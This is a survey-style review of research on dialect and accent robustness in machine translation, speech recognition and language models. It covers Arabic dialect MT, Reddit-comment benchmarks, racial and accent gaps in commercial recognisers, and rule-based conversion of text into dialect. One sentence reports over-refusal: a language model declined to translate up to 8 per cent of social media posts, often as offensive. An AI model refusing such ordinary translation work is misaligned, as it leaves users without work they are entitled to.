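Zbib, Malchiodi and colleagues paid online workers to translate 1.5 million words of Egyptian and Levantine web posts into English for *Machine Translation of Arabic Dialects* (2012). Levantine Arabic is spoken in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories. The whole project cost about 3 cents a word, roughly a tenth of the professional price. The researchers showed the Arabic as images so that workers could not paste it into translation software.

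They then trained statistical translation systems, which learn likely phrase translations from parallel text. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English.

| Training data | Egyptian posts | Levantine posts |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million words of MSA | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| 1.5 million words of dialect | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| Both | 20.1 | 19.1 |

The dialect data produced gains of 6.3 and 7.0 points with a hundredth as many words as the Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) data. Adding the MSA data made the results slightly worse.

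Some of the MSA system's mistakes came from words that look the same in Egyptian and MSA but have different meanings, so more MSA data would not have fixed them. The system translated an Egyptian sentence meaning "She told him, OK, let's count them" as "Medicine almighty promise", because the written forms of "OK", "come" and "count" in Egyptian can be read as "medicine", "almighty" and "promise" in MSA.

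The two training sets also differed in more than dialect. The MSA data was mainly formal newswire, while the dialect data came from the same kind of web posts as the test set. To check how much this mattered, Zbib and colleagues collected a separate test set from Egyptian Facebook pages. On this set, training on the dialect data scored only about 2 points higher than training on the MSA data, and training on both scored highest. Much of the original gain therefore probably came from similar topics and style in the training and test posts. They also checked whether the system had learned the habits of particular translators. When they removed from the training data everything translated by workers who had also worked on the Facebook test set, the score was no lower than with a random selection of the same size.

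A system trained only on 1.1 million words of Levantine scored 17.8 on Egyptian posts, at least 3 points above the Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) system. The two dialects may be closer to each other than either is to MSA, or the Levantine text may have helped because it also came from web posts. Zbib and colleagues mention both explanations, but their data cannot separate them.

### Converting dialect to the standard variety first

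Another way to use the plentiful MSA data is to convert a dialect sentence into MSA and then translate the result. Zbib and colleagues tested this on Levantine sentences that workers had rewritten in MSA by hand. Native speakers checked samples and confirmed that they were valid MSA. Automatic conversion would probably have done worse.

| Training data | BLEU, direct | BLEU, converted first | Unknown words, direct | Unknown words, converted first |
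|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA only | 12.3 | 14.6 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| MSA + 200,000 dialect words | 15.4 | 15.5 | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| MSA + 400,000 | 16.6 | 16.3 | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| MSA + 800,000 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| MSA + 1.5 million | 19.1 | 17.2 | 2.3% | 1.0% |

Conversion improved the score by 2.3 points when the system had been trained on no dialect data. By the time the training data included 400,000 words of dialect, direct translation was better, and its lead kept growing as more was added.

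Unknown words cannot explain this, because conversion reduced their number in every row. Zbib and colleagues conclude that the match between training and test text matters more than vocabulary. A converted sentence has standard words, but it is still online chat, so it does not look much like newswire. It also no longer looks like the dialect posts, so the system benefits less from having trained on them. Conversion is therefore most useful for dialects with almost no translated text.

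Researchers later made better use of the Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) data with neural systems. For *AraBench* (2020), Sajjad, Abdelali and colleagues trained such systems partly on Zbib's collection. On Egyptian, a system trained only on 36,000 Egyptian sentences had a BLEU score of 6.8, and one trained only on about 40 million MSA sentences scored 14.0. When they trained a system on MSA first and then continued training it on the Egyptian sentences (fine-tuning), it scored 19.3. For Levantine, which had 136,000 sentences, the scores were 16.4 with Levantine data alone, 10.8 with MSA alone and 19.9 with fine-tuning.

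The order of training may explain why Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) helped here but not in 2012. Zbib and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data, with a hundred times as much MSA as dialect. Fine-tuning uses the dialect data last, which gives this smaller collection more influence. But the type of system also changed, and neither study tested the two explanations separately.

### Changing one word

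In *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Fadaee and Monz (2020) made minimal changes to source sentences and checked whether the rest of the translation stayed the same. Dialect is a larger change, since it can alter most of the words in a sentence.

They took news sentences in English and German and altered each in one of four ways:

- deleting a common adverb, such as "now"
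- raising a number by between 1 and 5
- inserting a word that often appears between the words on either side
- changing the gender of a person, for example from "he" to "she"

This gave 10,000 variants, none with typing errors or rare words that could confuse a system. Each change should affect only one or two words of the translation, although the variants are not paraphrases, because "30 years" and "31 years" differ in meaning.

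Small changes to a source sentence often caused larger changes in its translation. One German sentence was about an accident involving a coach with 43 elderly passengers, and the system translated the passengers correctly. Changing 43 to 45 produced an English translation containing "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger".

Fadaee and Monz tested a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, and a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which can relate any word directly to any other. They counted the edits needed to turn one translation into the other and measured the distance between the first edit and the last, both in word pieces, the short units into which these systems split text. They called a change major if both figures were above 10. Major changes occurred for 18 per cent of variants with the recurrent network and 13 per cent with the Transformer.

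A major change in a translation can be harmless, because the new version may only paraphrase the old one. Annotators therefore compared 400 randomly chosen pairs of translations. They judged that the quality had changed in 26 per cent of cases for the recurrent model and 19 per cent for the Transformer. Fadaee and Monz use these rates to describe how volatile the models are. Some of the changes were improvements. In one example, adding "very" to a sentence corrected the translation of another word from "easier" to "relieved".

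The Transformer translated better than the other model, by roughly 4 to 5 BLEU points on most of the test sets, but it was only somewhat more stable. Even the difference in stability is uncertain, because a gap of 7 points could be due to chance if the 400 pairs were split evenly between the models.

This instability also makes other robustness tests harder to interpret. If changing a number can disturb a translation, some of the loss of quality seen after a change of dialect or style may have little to do with either. A test would need to include trivial changes, such as a different number, for comparison.

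### Reddit comments

*MTNT* (Michel and Neubig, 2018) tests translation of informal writing, using English, French and Japanese comments from the discussion site Reddit. The comments differ from news in their misspellings, slang, emojis, missing words, dialect and words from other languages, as in "This is so kawaii" (Japanese for "cute").

A program picked out the unusual comments. For English and French, it kept only comments with at least one word missing from a large collection of clean text. In all three languages, the comment also had to contain a line to which a simple language model trained on the clean text assigned a very low probability. The researchers discarded the most extreme cases, such as pictures made of characters, and sent 15,000 comments per language to professional translators. The final test had about 1,000 sentences for each translation direction between English and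 French and between English and Japanese.

Standard systems did much worse on the Reddit comments in MTNT than on news. From English to French, BLEU was 33.5 on news and 21.8 on Reddit. From French to English, it was 28.9 and 23.3. However, the Reddit and news sentences are not matched, so they differ in topic and difficulty as well as style. The comments were also selected for being unlike the usual training data, and such text tends to be hard for systems trained on that data. It is therefore unclear from these scores how much of the difficulty comes from spelling, slang or subject.

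Fine-tuning on other Reddit comments raised the scores to 29.7 and 30.3, so the French-to-English system scored higher on Reddit than it originally had on news. But its translations could still be wrong. Before fine-tuning, it translated a French comment meaning "I miss sulking in the underground, is that bad?" as something about not knowing "what is going on in the metro". Afterwards it produced "I do not want to be in the metro, it's serious?"

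Some of the improvement in BLEU may come from style. Before fine-tuning, the system used "it is not" and "I do not" more often than the references did, and "it's" and "I don't" less often. A system that learns to use contractions will match more phrases in the references even if it translates the meaning of the comments no more accurately. Michel and Neubig did not measure how much this contributed.

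### The WMT robustness tasks

In 2019 WMT organised a competition on translating newly collected Reddit comments in the same four directions. Eleven teams entered 23 submissions, which Li, Michel and colleagues (2019) describe in *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness*. The best system, from Naver Labs Europe, scored 47.9 BLEU on French to English, compared with 25.6 for the baseline.

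Much of this progress came from better translation systems in general. The team from Charles University in Prague reported that its ordinary Transformer scored more than 10 points above the baseline before any training on Reddit text, which added only about 2 more. Naver's team gained more than 5 points by removing bad sentence pairs from its training data. It also used methods aimed at informal text, such as handling capitalization separately from spelling so that the system did not treat a word in capitals as a new word. This helped considerably with comments written in capitals.

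Professional translators also rated the output, and their average ratings of the systems correlated with BLEU at 0.94 or higher in every translation direction. This is surprisingly high given the problems with paraphrase, but a high correlation is easier to get when systems range from very weak to very strong, as these did. The raters also saw the reference next to each translation, which may have biased them towards its wording.

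Naver's system for translating English to Japanese had the highest BLEU score, 17.7 against 16.9 for the system from the Japanese company NTT, but people rated NTT's system best. Li and colleagues found that NTT's system was better at producing colloquial Japanese.

The 2020 WMT robustness task paired English with German and Japanese. *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Specia, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes "zero-shot" test sets, for which teams had no training examples of the same kind. These test robustness better, since a team could no longer adapt its system to one website. The organisers also asked people to look for catastrophic errors, which an average score can hide.

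Several teams had added artificial noise to their training data, for example by dropping or doubling letters. This is much cheaper than collecting and translating real comments, but it does not fully prepare a system for them. Li and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Belinkov and Bisk, who found that training on artificial noise does not readily make a system robust to natural errors. They also cite a 2019 study by Karpukhin and others, who did get an improvement with a carefully chosen mixture of noise. Part of the problem is that training on swapped letters may help a system with "recieve", but not with "tbh" (to be honest) or a joke that depends on a Japanese word.

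### Language models and Arabic dialects

A language model can translate into a particular dialect if the user asks for it. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, tested this by translating short texts in both directions between English and Arabic, including Modern Standard Arabic and the dialects of 15 countries.

Most models translated fairly well into English, but their results varied much more when translating into dialect. Jais-2-70B, which specialises in Arabic, had the highest overall BLEU score at 25.4. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini came next with 15.0, and most of the others scored below 10.

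GPT-4.1-mini scored 6.0 against Egyptian references when asked for "Arabic" and 23.6 when asked for Egyptian Arabic. Naming the dialect helped less for Tunisian, raising the score from 2.6 to 7.6.

The researchers also rated four models by hand on 100 Egyptian sentences, separately scoring accuracy and how well the output matched the dialect.

| Model | Accuracy (0 to 100) | Egyptian dialect (0 to 100) | BLEU, all varieties |
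|---|---|---|---|
| Jais-2-70B | 94.6 | 98.5 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.3 | 96.0 | 15.0 |
| Command-R (August 2024) | 93.4 | 86.8 | 11.1 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 93.0 | 36.4 | 7.0 |

All four models conveyed the meaning about equally well. EuroLLM scored low largely because it answered in Modern Standard Arabic when asked for Egyptian. An Egyptian reader would probably understand the translation but find it oddly formal. However, the BLEU column covers every variety, and Egyptian was GPT-4.1-mini's best dialect. Nobody rated the Tunisian or Moroccan translations, and their accuracy may well be lower.

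Jon and colleagues warn that the models may have seen the test sentences during training. That would inflate the high scores, but the low ones would still be informative. The models are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the results do not show what those can do.

### Language models and informal text

It is not obvious what a good translation of informal text should look like. A translator can turn "niceeee" into a standard word or an equally stretched one. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, compared the instructions behind four collections of translated social media posts on twelve features, including slang abbreviations, capitals and swearing. The instructions for the most standardising collection, RoCS-MT, matched those for the least standardising, PFSMB, on only five of the twelve.

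The researchers then gave these instructions to language models. Google's Gemma-2-9B usually scored best or nearly best on a collection when given the instructions written for that collection. It scored lower on RoCS-MT when given instructions from the three less standardising collections. The scores came from COMET, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation by comparing it with the source text and a reference translation.

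Instructions could raise scores a great deal without improving comprehension. With them, Gemma gained up to about 9 COMET points on one collection of tweets, mostly because it stopped leaving out usernames. It still mistranslated unfamiliar spellings. With or without instructions, it translated "Thomas stoplé" as "Thomas stopped", although "stoplé" was a French writer's spelling of *s'il te plaît* ("please"). Copying the style sometimes caused new mistakes, such as "my life is sad rn now", where "rn" already means "right now".

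Models also failed for reasons unrelated to language. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B refused to translate up to 8 per cent of posts in some collections, often on the grounds that they were offensive. A refusal lowers the average score as a bad translation does, so a model that refuses often can look less robust than it is.

Nishimwe and colleagues suggest using several references with different degrees of formality when style does not matter. In the German experiments, adding reworded references to ordinary ones did not improve BLEU's rankings, which gives some reason for caution. Formal and informal references may differ enough to work better, but this needs testing.

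### Whether to trust the scores on dialect

For translation from dialect into English, BLEU is reasonably informative about large differences. The output is in standard English for every dialect, and a parallel test set has the same references for each, so any bias towards particular wording should affect the dialects about equally. Small differences between systems are less reliable, as the German experiments show.

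Translation into dialect is harder to score, partly because dialects often have no fixed spelling. *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* (2026) reports that inconsistent spacing between words made BLEU underestimate the quality of translations into Bengali dialects. Similarity scores based on sentence embeddings were uniformly high for all five dialects, so they could not be used to detect the wrong dialect words that mattered to human judges.

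BLEU can also give a higher score to a system that does not use the dialect. *Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech* (2025) reports that a program that copied its input earned a high BLEU score for translation from standard Korean into the dialect of Jeju island. Similarly, in the Arabic results, GPT-4.1-mini scored 21.0 against Omani references when asked for "Arabic" but only 18.6 when asked for Omani, perhaps because those references are close to MSA. With Egyptian references, its score was 17.6 points lower when the prompt did not name the dialect. A BLEU score therefore depends partly on how much the dialect reference resembles the standard variety, so scores for different dialects are not comparable.

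COMET is a poor replacement for BLEU. Jon and colleagues found that it scored Modern Standard Arabic above correct dialect, even when it had a dialect reference. Their human ratings agreed much better with BLEU than with COMET, but they covered only four models, which makes this weak support for BLEU. The human score was also an average of accuracy and dialect, and accuracy hardly varied, so BLEU mostly tracked whether a model used Egyptian Arabic.

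*Context-Aware Dialectal Arabic Machine Translation* (2026) presents a system that scored lower than its competitors, which its developers attribute to the metric's reference translations being dominated by Modern Standard Arabic. That could be true, but their evidence consists of examples and ratings from another language model, with no ratings by native speakers. *Vuyko Mistral* (2025), on the Hutsul dialect of Ukrainian, also relies mainly on a language model's ratings. Native speakers would need to rate accuracy and dialect separately to show whether such systems produce good dialect or bad translations.

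## Speech recognition across dialects and accents since 2017

Around 2007, error rates of 27 per cent were not unusual in speech recognition. By 2016, Microsoft had a recogniser with a word error rate (WER) of 6.3 per cent on American telephone conversations. Tatman (2017), in *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, asked whether all speakers had benefited from this progress.

One test of YouTube's automatic captions used 80 videos from the accent tag, an internet craze in which people say where they come from and read out a list of words. The list includes "caramel", "pecan" and "route", which English speakers pronounce in different ways. The speakers were eight men and eight women from each of California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland. The captions had more errors for Scottish speakers than for the Americans or New Zealanders, and more for women than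 for men.

Each speaker appeared in only one recording, so a high error rate could come from the speaker's dialect, an unclear voice or a poor microphone. Recording problems should partly average out over 16 people per region, but Tatman could not measure how much they mattered. The speakers also said isolated words, so the recogniser had no sentence context to use, and the test covered accent but not grammar.

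Tatman tested whether pitch explained the gender gap by recording an American woman reading the list clearly in a quiet room, then raising and lowering the pitch by up to 60 hertz. Pitch made no significant difference, and the captions had only 9 errors in 434 words across all seven versions. Careful reading may have kept errors low, or the captioning may have improved since people uploaded the other videos.

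Tatman and Kasten (2017) compared YouTube's captions with Microsoft's Bing Speech on four American dialects. YouTube's error rates differed significantly by dialect and race, and were lowest for General American and for white speakers. Bing's also differed, but not significantly. The gender gap previously reported for YouTube's captions did not reappear.

### Five commercial recognisers in 2020

Koenecke and colleagues ran a much larger audit using interviews with 73 Black speakers in three places in the eastern United States and 42 white speakers in two parts of California. They matched 2,141 clips from each group by speaker age, speaker gender and clip length, for a total of 19.8 hours.

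The average word error rate (WER) across recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, at 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple's was the least accurate, at 0.45 and 0.23. Black men had the highest error rate, 0.41, compared with 0.30 for Black women, 0.21 for white men and 0.17 for white women.

The averages do not show how often a transcript was nearly useless. The word error rate exceeded 50 per cent in 23 per cent of the Black speakers' clips but only 1.6 per cent of the white speakers'.

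To check whether dialect was responsible, a linguist counted features of African American English in 150 clips from Black speakers. Dialect density is the number of these features divided by the number of words. For example, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name" has 13 words and five features, so its density is 0.38. Three of the features are in the pronunciation, such as a "d"-like consonant at the start of "that". The two grammatical features are "done" marking a completed action and "name" without a plural -s.

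| Place | Average dialect density | Median WER |
|---|---|---|
| Rochester, New York | 0.047 | 0.20 |
| Washington, DC | 0.088 | 0.31 |
| Princeville, North Carolina | 0.19 | 0.38 |

Black speakers in Rochester, who used few dialect features, had an error rate close to the white Californians' medians of 0.15 and 0.18. Sound quality could explain some of the difference between places, since interviewers in Princeville used cassette tape. But interviewers in Rochester and Washington both recorded digitally, and error rates still differed between the two cities. In the main comparison, all the white speakers came from California and all the Black speakers from the east, so regional accents may have contributed to the gap.

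### Sound or grammar

Recognisers of the older design still combined two scores, as in the 1990s, to choose the sequence of words *W* that best accounts for the audio *A*:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W \; P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

The acoustic model scores how well the words fit the sound, *P(A | W)*, and the language model scores how likely the wording is, *P(W)*. Either can fail on dialect. If a speaker drops the last consonant of "test", the sound may fit "Tess" better. If a speaker says "he a pastor", the language model may score "he's a pastor" higher because its training text contained few sentences without the verb.

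Koenecke and colleagues first looked for a problem with the language models. They could not inspect the commercial ones, so they reconstructed each system's vocabulary from its transcripts and found that it covered 98 to 99 per cent of the words spoken by each group. They then measured the perplexity of the human transcripts under three public language models. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model treats as reasonable choices for the next word, so lower values mean more predictable text. Under GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, perplexity averaged 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers. Black speakers' words were easier to predict overall, partly because they used fewer different words.

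Their dialect grammar was harder to predict. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". Such phrases were probably too rare to affect the average much, since the clips checked for dialect averaged 47 words and had only 0.5 dialect features of grammar, compared with 3.5 of sound.

The researchers next compared 206 phrases of five to eight words that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both happened to say, such as "and then a lot of the".

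| Recogniser | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| IBM | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Amazon | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Google | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Microsoft | 0.13 | 0.07 |

A language model gives a phrase the same probability no matter who says it, so the difference must come from the sound, including rhythm and pitch, or from the recordings. Koenecke and colleagues conclude that the acoustic models caused most of the gap, probably because developers had trained them on too little speech from Black people.

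The test is good evidence that pronunciation matters, but it cannot rule out an effect of grammar. White speakers also said every phrase, so few phrases are likely to contain grammar specific to African American English. The average gap was about 10 points on these phrases and 16 points on the full clips. Grammar could explain some of that difference, although the full clips were harder for both groups.

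Martin and Tang tested the effect of grammar more directly using habitual "be", as in "I be in my office by 7:30". It sounds the same as other uses of "be", so pronunciation should not make it much harder to recognise. In interviews with African American speakers, Google's recogniser got 32.7 per cent of habitual uses right, compared with 71.6 per cent of other uses. The difference remained after they allowed for the speaker, speaking speed, background noise and errors in the surrounding words.

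When Google's system received the speaker's full turn as added context, its accuracy rose to 76.9 per cent on ordinary "be" but fell to 28.5 per cent on habitual "be". This suggests that its language model was steering the transcript towards standard phrases such as "I'll be in my office". However, DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source recogniser, improved on both uses with more context.

Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, compared a grammatical feature, a missing "is" or "are" ("they almost alike"), with a sound feature, a missing final consonant ("tes'" for "test"), in 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. Across five publicly available recognisers, word error rate (WER) was 9.7 to 13.6 points higher on utterances with the verb missing than on those that included it. A missing consonant made the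 word it was dropped from harder to recognise but raised the WER of the utterance by at most 3.2 points.

These results may understate the effect of pronunciation. The researchers could identify missing verbs in the transcripts, but they used a program to decide whether each speaker had dropped a consonant. The program agreed with one human annotator on 64 per cent of words and with the other on 41 per cent, while the annotators agreed with each other on 60 per cent. If the program misclassified many words, the difference between the groups would look smaller than it is. The effect of a missing verb was smaller, at 3.0 to 9.0 points, in utterances that also contained a word like "test", whether or not the speaker had dropped the consonant.

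Pronunciation probably causes more errors in total, because the clips from the 2020 audit contain about seven times as many dialect features of pronunciation as of grammar. But a grammatical feature can cause more errors in the sentence where it occurs, so training the acoustic model on more Black speakers may not be enough. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2025 study by Serditova, Tang and Steffens, which found that pronunciation also accounted for most errors in Newcastle English, while local words and grammar caused some.

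### Vowels in the Pacific Northwest

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, looked for the sounds that cause errors. They compared African American, white, ChicanX (Mexican American) and Yakama (Native American) speakers, four from each group. All 16 lived in the Pacific Northwest, which avoids the regional difference in the 2020 audit. The speakers read single words inside the phrase "write ___ today".

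Researchers tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM in 2022. The average word error rate was 15 per cent for white speakers, 20 per cent for African American speakers, 21 per cent for Yakama speakers and 23 per cent for ChicanX speakers. Google's system had error rates of 26 per cent for African American speakers and 16 per cent for white speakers, while IBM's had a rate of 21 per cent for both groups.

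Scott and colleagues also calculated a phonetic error rate. They looked up the standard pronunciation of each word in the system's transcript and compared it, sound by sound, with what the speaker had said. A system that writes "into da" for "in today" gets both words wrong but nearly all the sounds right. The phonetic error rate was 42 to 54 per cent lower than WER, depending on the system, which means that many of the wrong words sounded similar to the right ones.

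They then checked how often errors coincided with eleven features of pronunciation. They conclude that two vowel features are particularly important for African American speakers, keeping the vowels of "cot" and "caught" distinct and pronouncing "pin" and "pen" alike. But with Google's system, only five of the 2,075 errors for African American speakers coincided with the "caught" feature, compared with one of the 1,340 errors for white speakers. No feature that they counted coincided with more than nine errors in any group on any system, so these features can explain only a tiny part of the gap.

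The study also concludes that pronunciation matters more than grammar, but it cannot support this because everyone read the same phrase. Comparing the two would require conversations from many more speakers.

### Recognisers trained end to end

Many newer recognisers use one neural network to turn sound into text, instead of separate acoustic and language models. Developers train the whole network on recordings paired with transcripts. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of such recordings from the internet. Such a network in effect directly estimates *P(W | A)*, the probability of the words given the audio, so researchers can no longer test the two components separately.

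Both kinds of failure can still occur. Wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser from Meta, turns successive slices of sound into letters without a language model. Mojarad and Tang noticed that it often spells words as the speaker pronounced them, such as "tes" for "test" or "dat" for "that". Whisper chooses each word partly based on the words it has already written, so it also learns which word sequences are common in its training transcripts. In some of the newest systems, a network that processes sound passes its output to a language model already trained on large amounts of text.

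If that text is mostly standard English, the language model might make recognition worse for dialect speakers. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested this with nine models covering all three designs. They used recordings of people from seven ethnic groups in the United States reading the same sentences.

Black speakers had the highest error rate with every model, but adding a pretrained language model did not consistently widen the gaps between groups. The highest group error rate was 2.3 times the lowest with Granite-8B, which includes a pretrained language model, and 3.1 to 4.0 times the lowest with the three versions of Whisper. These results are reassuring about pronunciation, but because all speakers said the same sentences, they don't show how the models handle grammar that speakers of a dialect would use spontaneously.

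Larger models did not always do better on accents. On 511 recordings of Indian-accented English, the word error rate was 17.6 per cent for Whisper-small, 13.2 per cent for Whisper-medium and 19.0 per cent for the larger Whisper-large-v3. About half of the largest model's errors were extra words, often because it repeated itself. For one sentence, it wrote "the 1st day of" over and over. All five systems with pretrained language models inserted far fewer extra words on the same recordings.

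Poor recordings can also widen a gap that looks small in clean audio. Adding background noise raised the WER of Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B recogniser from 7.8 to 11.3 per cent on Indian accents, while its WER on Canadian accents fell slightly, from 4.6 to 3.9 per cent. When the audio was very severely degraded, the ratio between groups' error rates often shrank, but only because the models did badly for everyone.

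Mojarad and Tang cite a 2026 study by Magaro and others that helps explain why unfamiliar grammar is still a problem. Whisper-large-v3 and two other recognisers outperformed human listeners on coherent sentences, but did about as well as people when the surrounding words were scrambled. Modern recognisers seem to benefit a lot from predictable word order, and dialect grammar would reduce that advantage if it was rare in their training data.

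### Speech language models and Japanese dialects

Mizumoto and colleagues tested whether models understood Japanese dialect speech by having them translate it into English. They connected Whisper's audio encoder to four text models, then compared the resulting speech language models with the text models. They measured robustness as the BLEU score on dialect divided by the score on standard Japanese. The dialects fell into two groups, each with its own set of sentences.

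| Base model | Text, set 1 | Speech, set 1 | Text, set 2 | Speech, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.839 | 0.698 | 0.725 | 0.640 |
| LLMJP | 0.857 | 0.777 | 0.769 | 0.779 |
| Sarashina | 0.840 | 0.757 | 0.810 | 0.726 |
| Swallow | 0.845 | 0.769 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

Dialect caused a larger proportional loss in speech than in text, except with LLMJP on the second set. Across individual dialects and models, robustness in text had a correlation of 0.848 with robustness in speech. Mizumoto and colleagues therefore conclude that a model's robustness to dialect in text strongly predicts its robustness in speech.

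Much of this correlation may reflect differences between dialects rather than between models. The Tsugaru dialect of northern Japan, for example, has many words that are uncommon in standard Japanese, so it is difficult in both text and speech. To find out whether robustness is a stable property of a model, researchers need to compare models on the same dialects. In this comparison, the four models ranked in the same order for text and speech on the first set but not on the second, and four models are too few to settle the question.

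The researchers then added about 2,500 dialect recordings to the roughly 3 million standard recordings in the training data, and robustness improved for most dialects. The dialbect recordings used for training and testing had different dialects and sentences, so the improvement did not depend on having the same dialect in both. The models may have learned something useful about dialects in general, or become better at handling recordings from this collection.

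In the first experiments, the researchers kept Whisper's sound-processing network fixed. When they trained it too, the models became even more robust, particularly on Tsugaru and other dialects where the earlier models had done badly. But the researchers also trained these models for twice as many steps, which may explain some of the gain.

The ratio also makes the gains harder to judge because it can rise when a model gets worse at standard Japanese. Dialect training changed BLEU on standard Japanese by up to about 0.02 in either direction. Some speech models had ratios well above 1, which Mizumoto and colleagues attribute to the synthetic voice they used for the standard sentences.

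### Whether the gap has narrowed

The best recent recognisers have much lower error rates for Black speakers on read sentences than commercial systems had on interviews in 2020. The relative gap in error rates between Black speakers and other speakers can still be large.

| Test | WER, Black speakers (per cent) | WER, white speakers (per cent) | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, interviews, average of five systems | 35 | 19 | 16 | 1.8 |
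| 2020, identical phrases, average of five systems | 19 | 10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 2026, read sentences, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| 2026, read sentences, Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2 | 9.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The 2020 and 2026 tests used different speakers and kinds of speech, so the table does not measure progress directly. Sentences read into a phone are probably easier to recognise than speech in an interview. Qwen was better than Whisper for both groups, even though its gap between them was wider. Whisper's gap was small partly because its error rate for white speakers was high, compared with only about 3.3 per cent for the ethnic group with the fewest errors.

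The five recognisers in Mojarad and Tang's study had error rates of 28.5 to 56.4 per cent on conversational African American English. The smallest version of Whisper had the lowest rate, so larger versions might do considerably better. The study had no white comparison group and used only utterances in which the two dialect features could occur, so its results do not show whether the gap in interviews has narrowed since 2020.

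Progress on other accents is uneven. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mainly of people speaking English as a second language. For each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent on which the recognisers made the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish compared with southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented compared with mainstream American English.

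The gap shrank significantly over time on only two of the eight sets. On one of these, the British Isles set, it widened again with the latest releases, returning to its average of about 9 points with Meta's Omnilingual model of November 2025. With only 16 systems, a gradual improvement on the other sets could easily fail to reach significance. The systems also had different purposes. Meta's MMS, for example, made far more errors on some accents than the recogniser released before it, but its developers were trying to cover more than 1,000 languages.

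Choosing training data for a particular dialect can help. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes using a dialect classifier to select recordings for further training. This lowered WER on African American English by 7.7 per cent and the gap with mainstream American English by 38.9 per cent, both in relative terms. If accuracy on mainstream speech stayed the same, the original gap was about a fifth of the original WER on African American English, much smaller than in the 2020 audit.

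Balancing the training data across dialects may not equalise a speech recogniser's performance on them. In a 2023 study of Irish by Lonergan and others, cited by Mojarad and Tang, a recogniser trained on a balanced mixture of dialects still performed unequally across them.

### What the word error rate misses

Word error rate (WER) counts every word equally, so it can hide an error that reverses the meaning. A system that writes "I can work Friday" for "I can't work Friday" makes only one error in four words. An audit could report errors in negatives, numbers and names separately.

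Some errors are also hard for a reader to notice. Whisper-large-v3 transcribed the Indian-accented sentence "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Because the transcript is a normal sentence, a reader has less reason to suspect a mistake than if the words were garbled. Ginjala and colleagues classed about 9 per cent of the words that Whisper inserted on these recordings as inventions that changed the meaning.

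WER can also penalise a system for reproducing a dialect accurately. The transcripts in Mojarad and Tang's study use standard spelling regardless of pronunciation, so "tes" counts as an error even if the speaker said exactly that. The transcripts do keep the speaker's grammar, so changing "they almost alike" to "they are almost alike" counts as an error even though the meaning is the same. That change may be harmless in a message to a friend, but a court or a linguist may need the exact words.

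WER also does not measure the effort people make to be understood. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) argues that evaluations of recognisers should include users' experiences and the emotional effects of errors. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2021 study by Mengesha and others, in which African Americans reported that errors made them feel the technology was not for them, and that they changed the way they spoke to it. If changing their speech works, the measured error rate falls even though the recogniser is no better at their dialect.

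## Written dialect in language models since 2022

Written tests isolate the effect of a dialect's words, grammar and spelling, because text carries no accent or microphone noise. These tests also take little work to build, because researchers can convert existing questions into dialect and keep the answers. They have used rules, human writers and other language models for the conversion, and how much performance drops depends heavily on the method.

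### Inserting grammar by rule

*VALUE* (2022) introduced 11 rules that turn Standard American English into African American English and applied them to GLUE, a widely used set of language-understanding tests. Ziems and colleagues extended the approach to 189 rules in *Multi-VALUE*, working from eWAVE, an atlas in which 87 linguists documented the grammar of 75 varieties of English.

Here is how three rules of this kind would change a sentence.

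| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | There's some food in the fridge, but he doesn't want any of it. |
| "It's" for "there's" | It's some food in the fridge, but he doesn't want any of it. |
| Same verb form for every person | It's some food in the fridge, but he don't want any of it. |
| Double negative | It's some food in the fridge, but he don't want none of it. |

A speaker of African American English might accept each change and still object to the result. People use more or fewer of these features depending on the reader, and few would put all three in one sentence of a job application. The rules also don't change vocabulary. A speaker might say "he ain't tryna eat none of it", but no grammar rule would turn "want to" into "tryna".

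Some rules restructure the whole sentence. Colloquial Singapore English has a passive with "give", so one rule changes "The thief was caught by the police" to "The thief give the police catch". The same rule changes "The cake was baked by my aunt" to "The cake give my aunt bake", which a Singaporean might reject because speakers mostly use this passive for unpleasant events.

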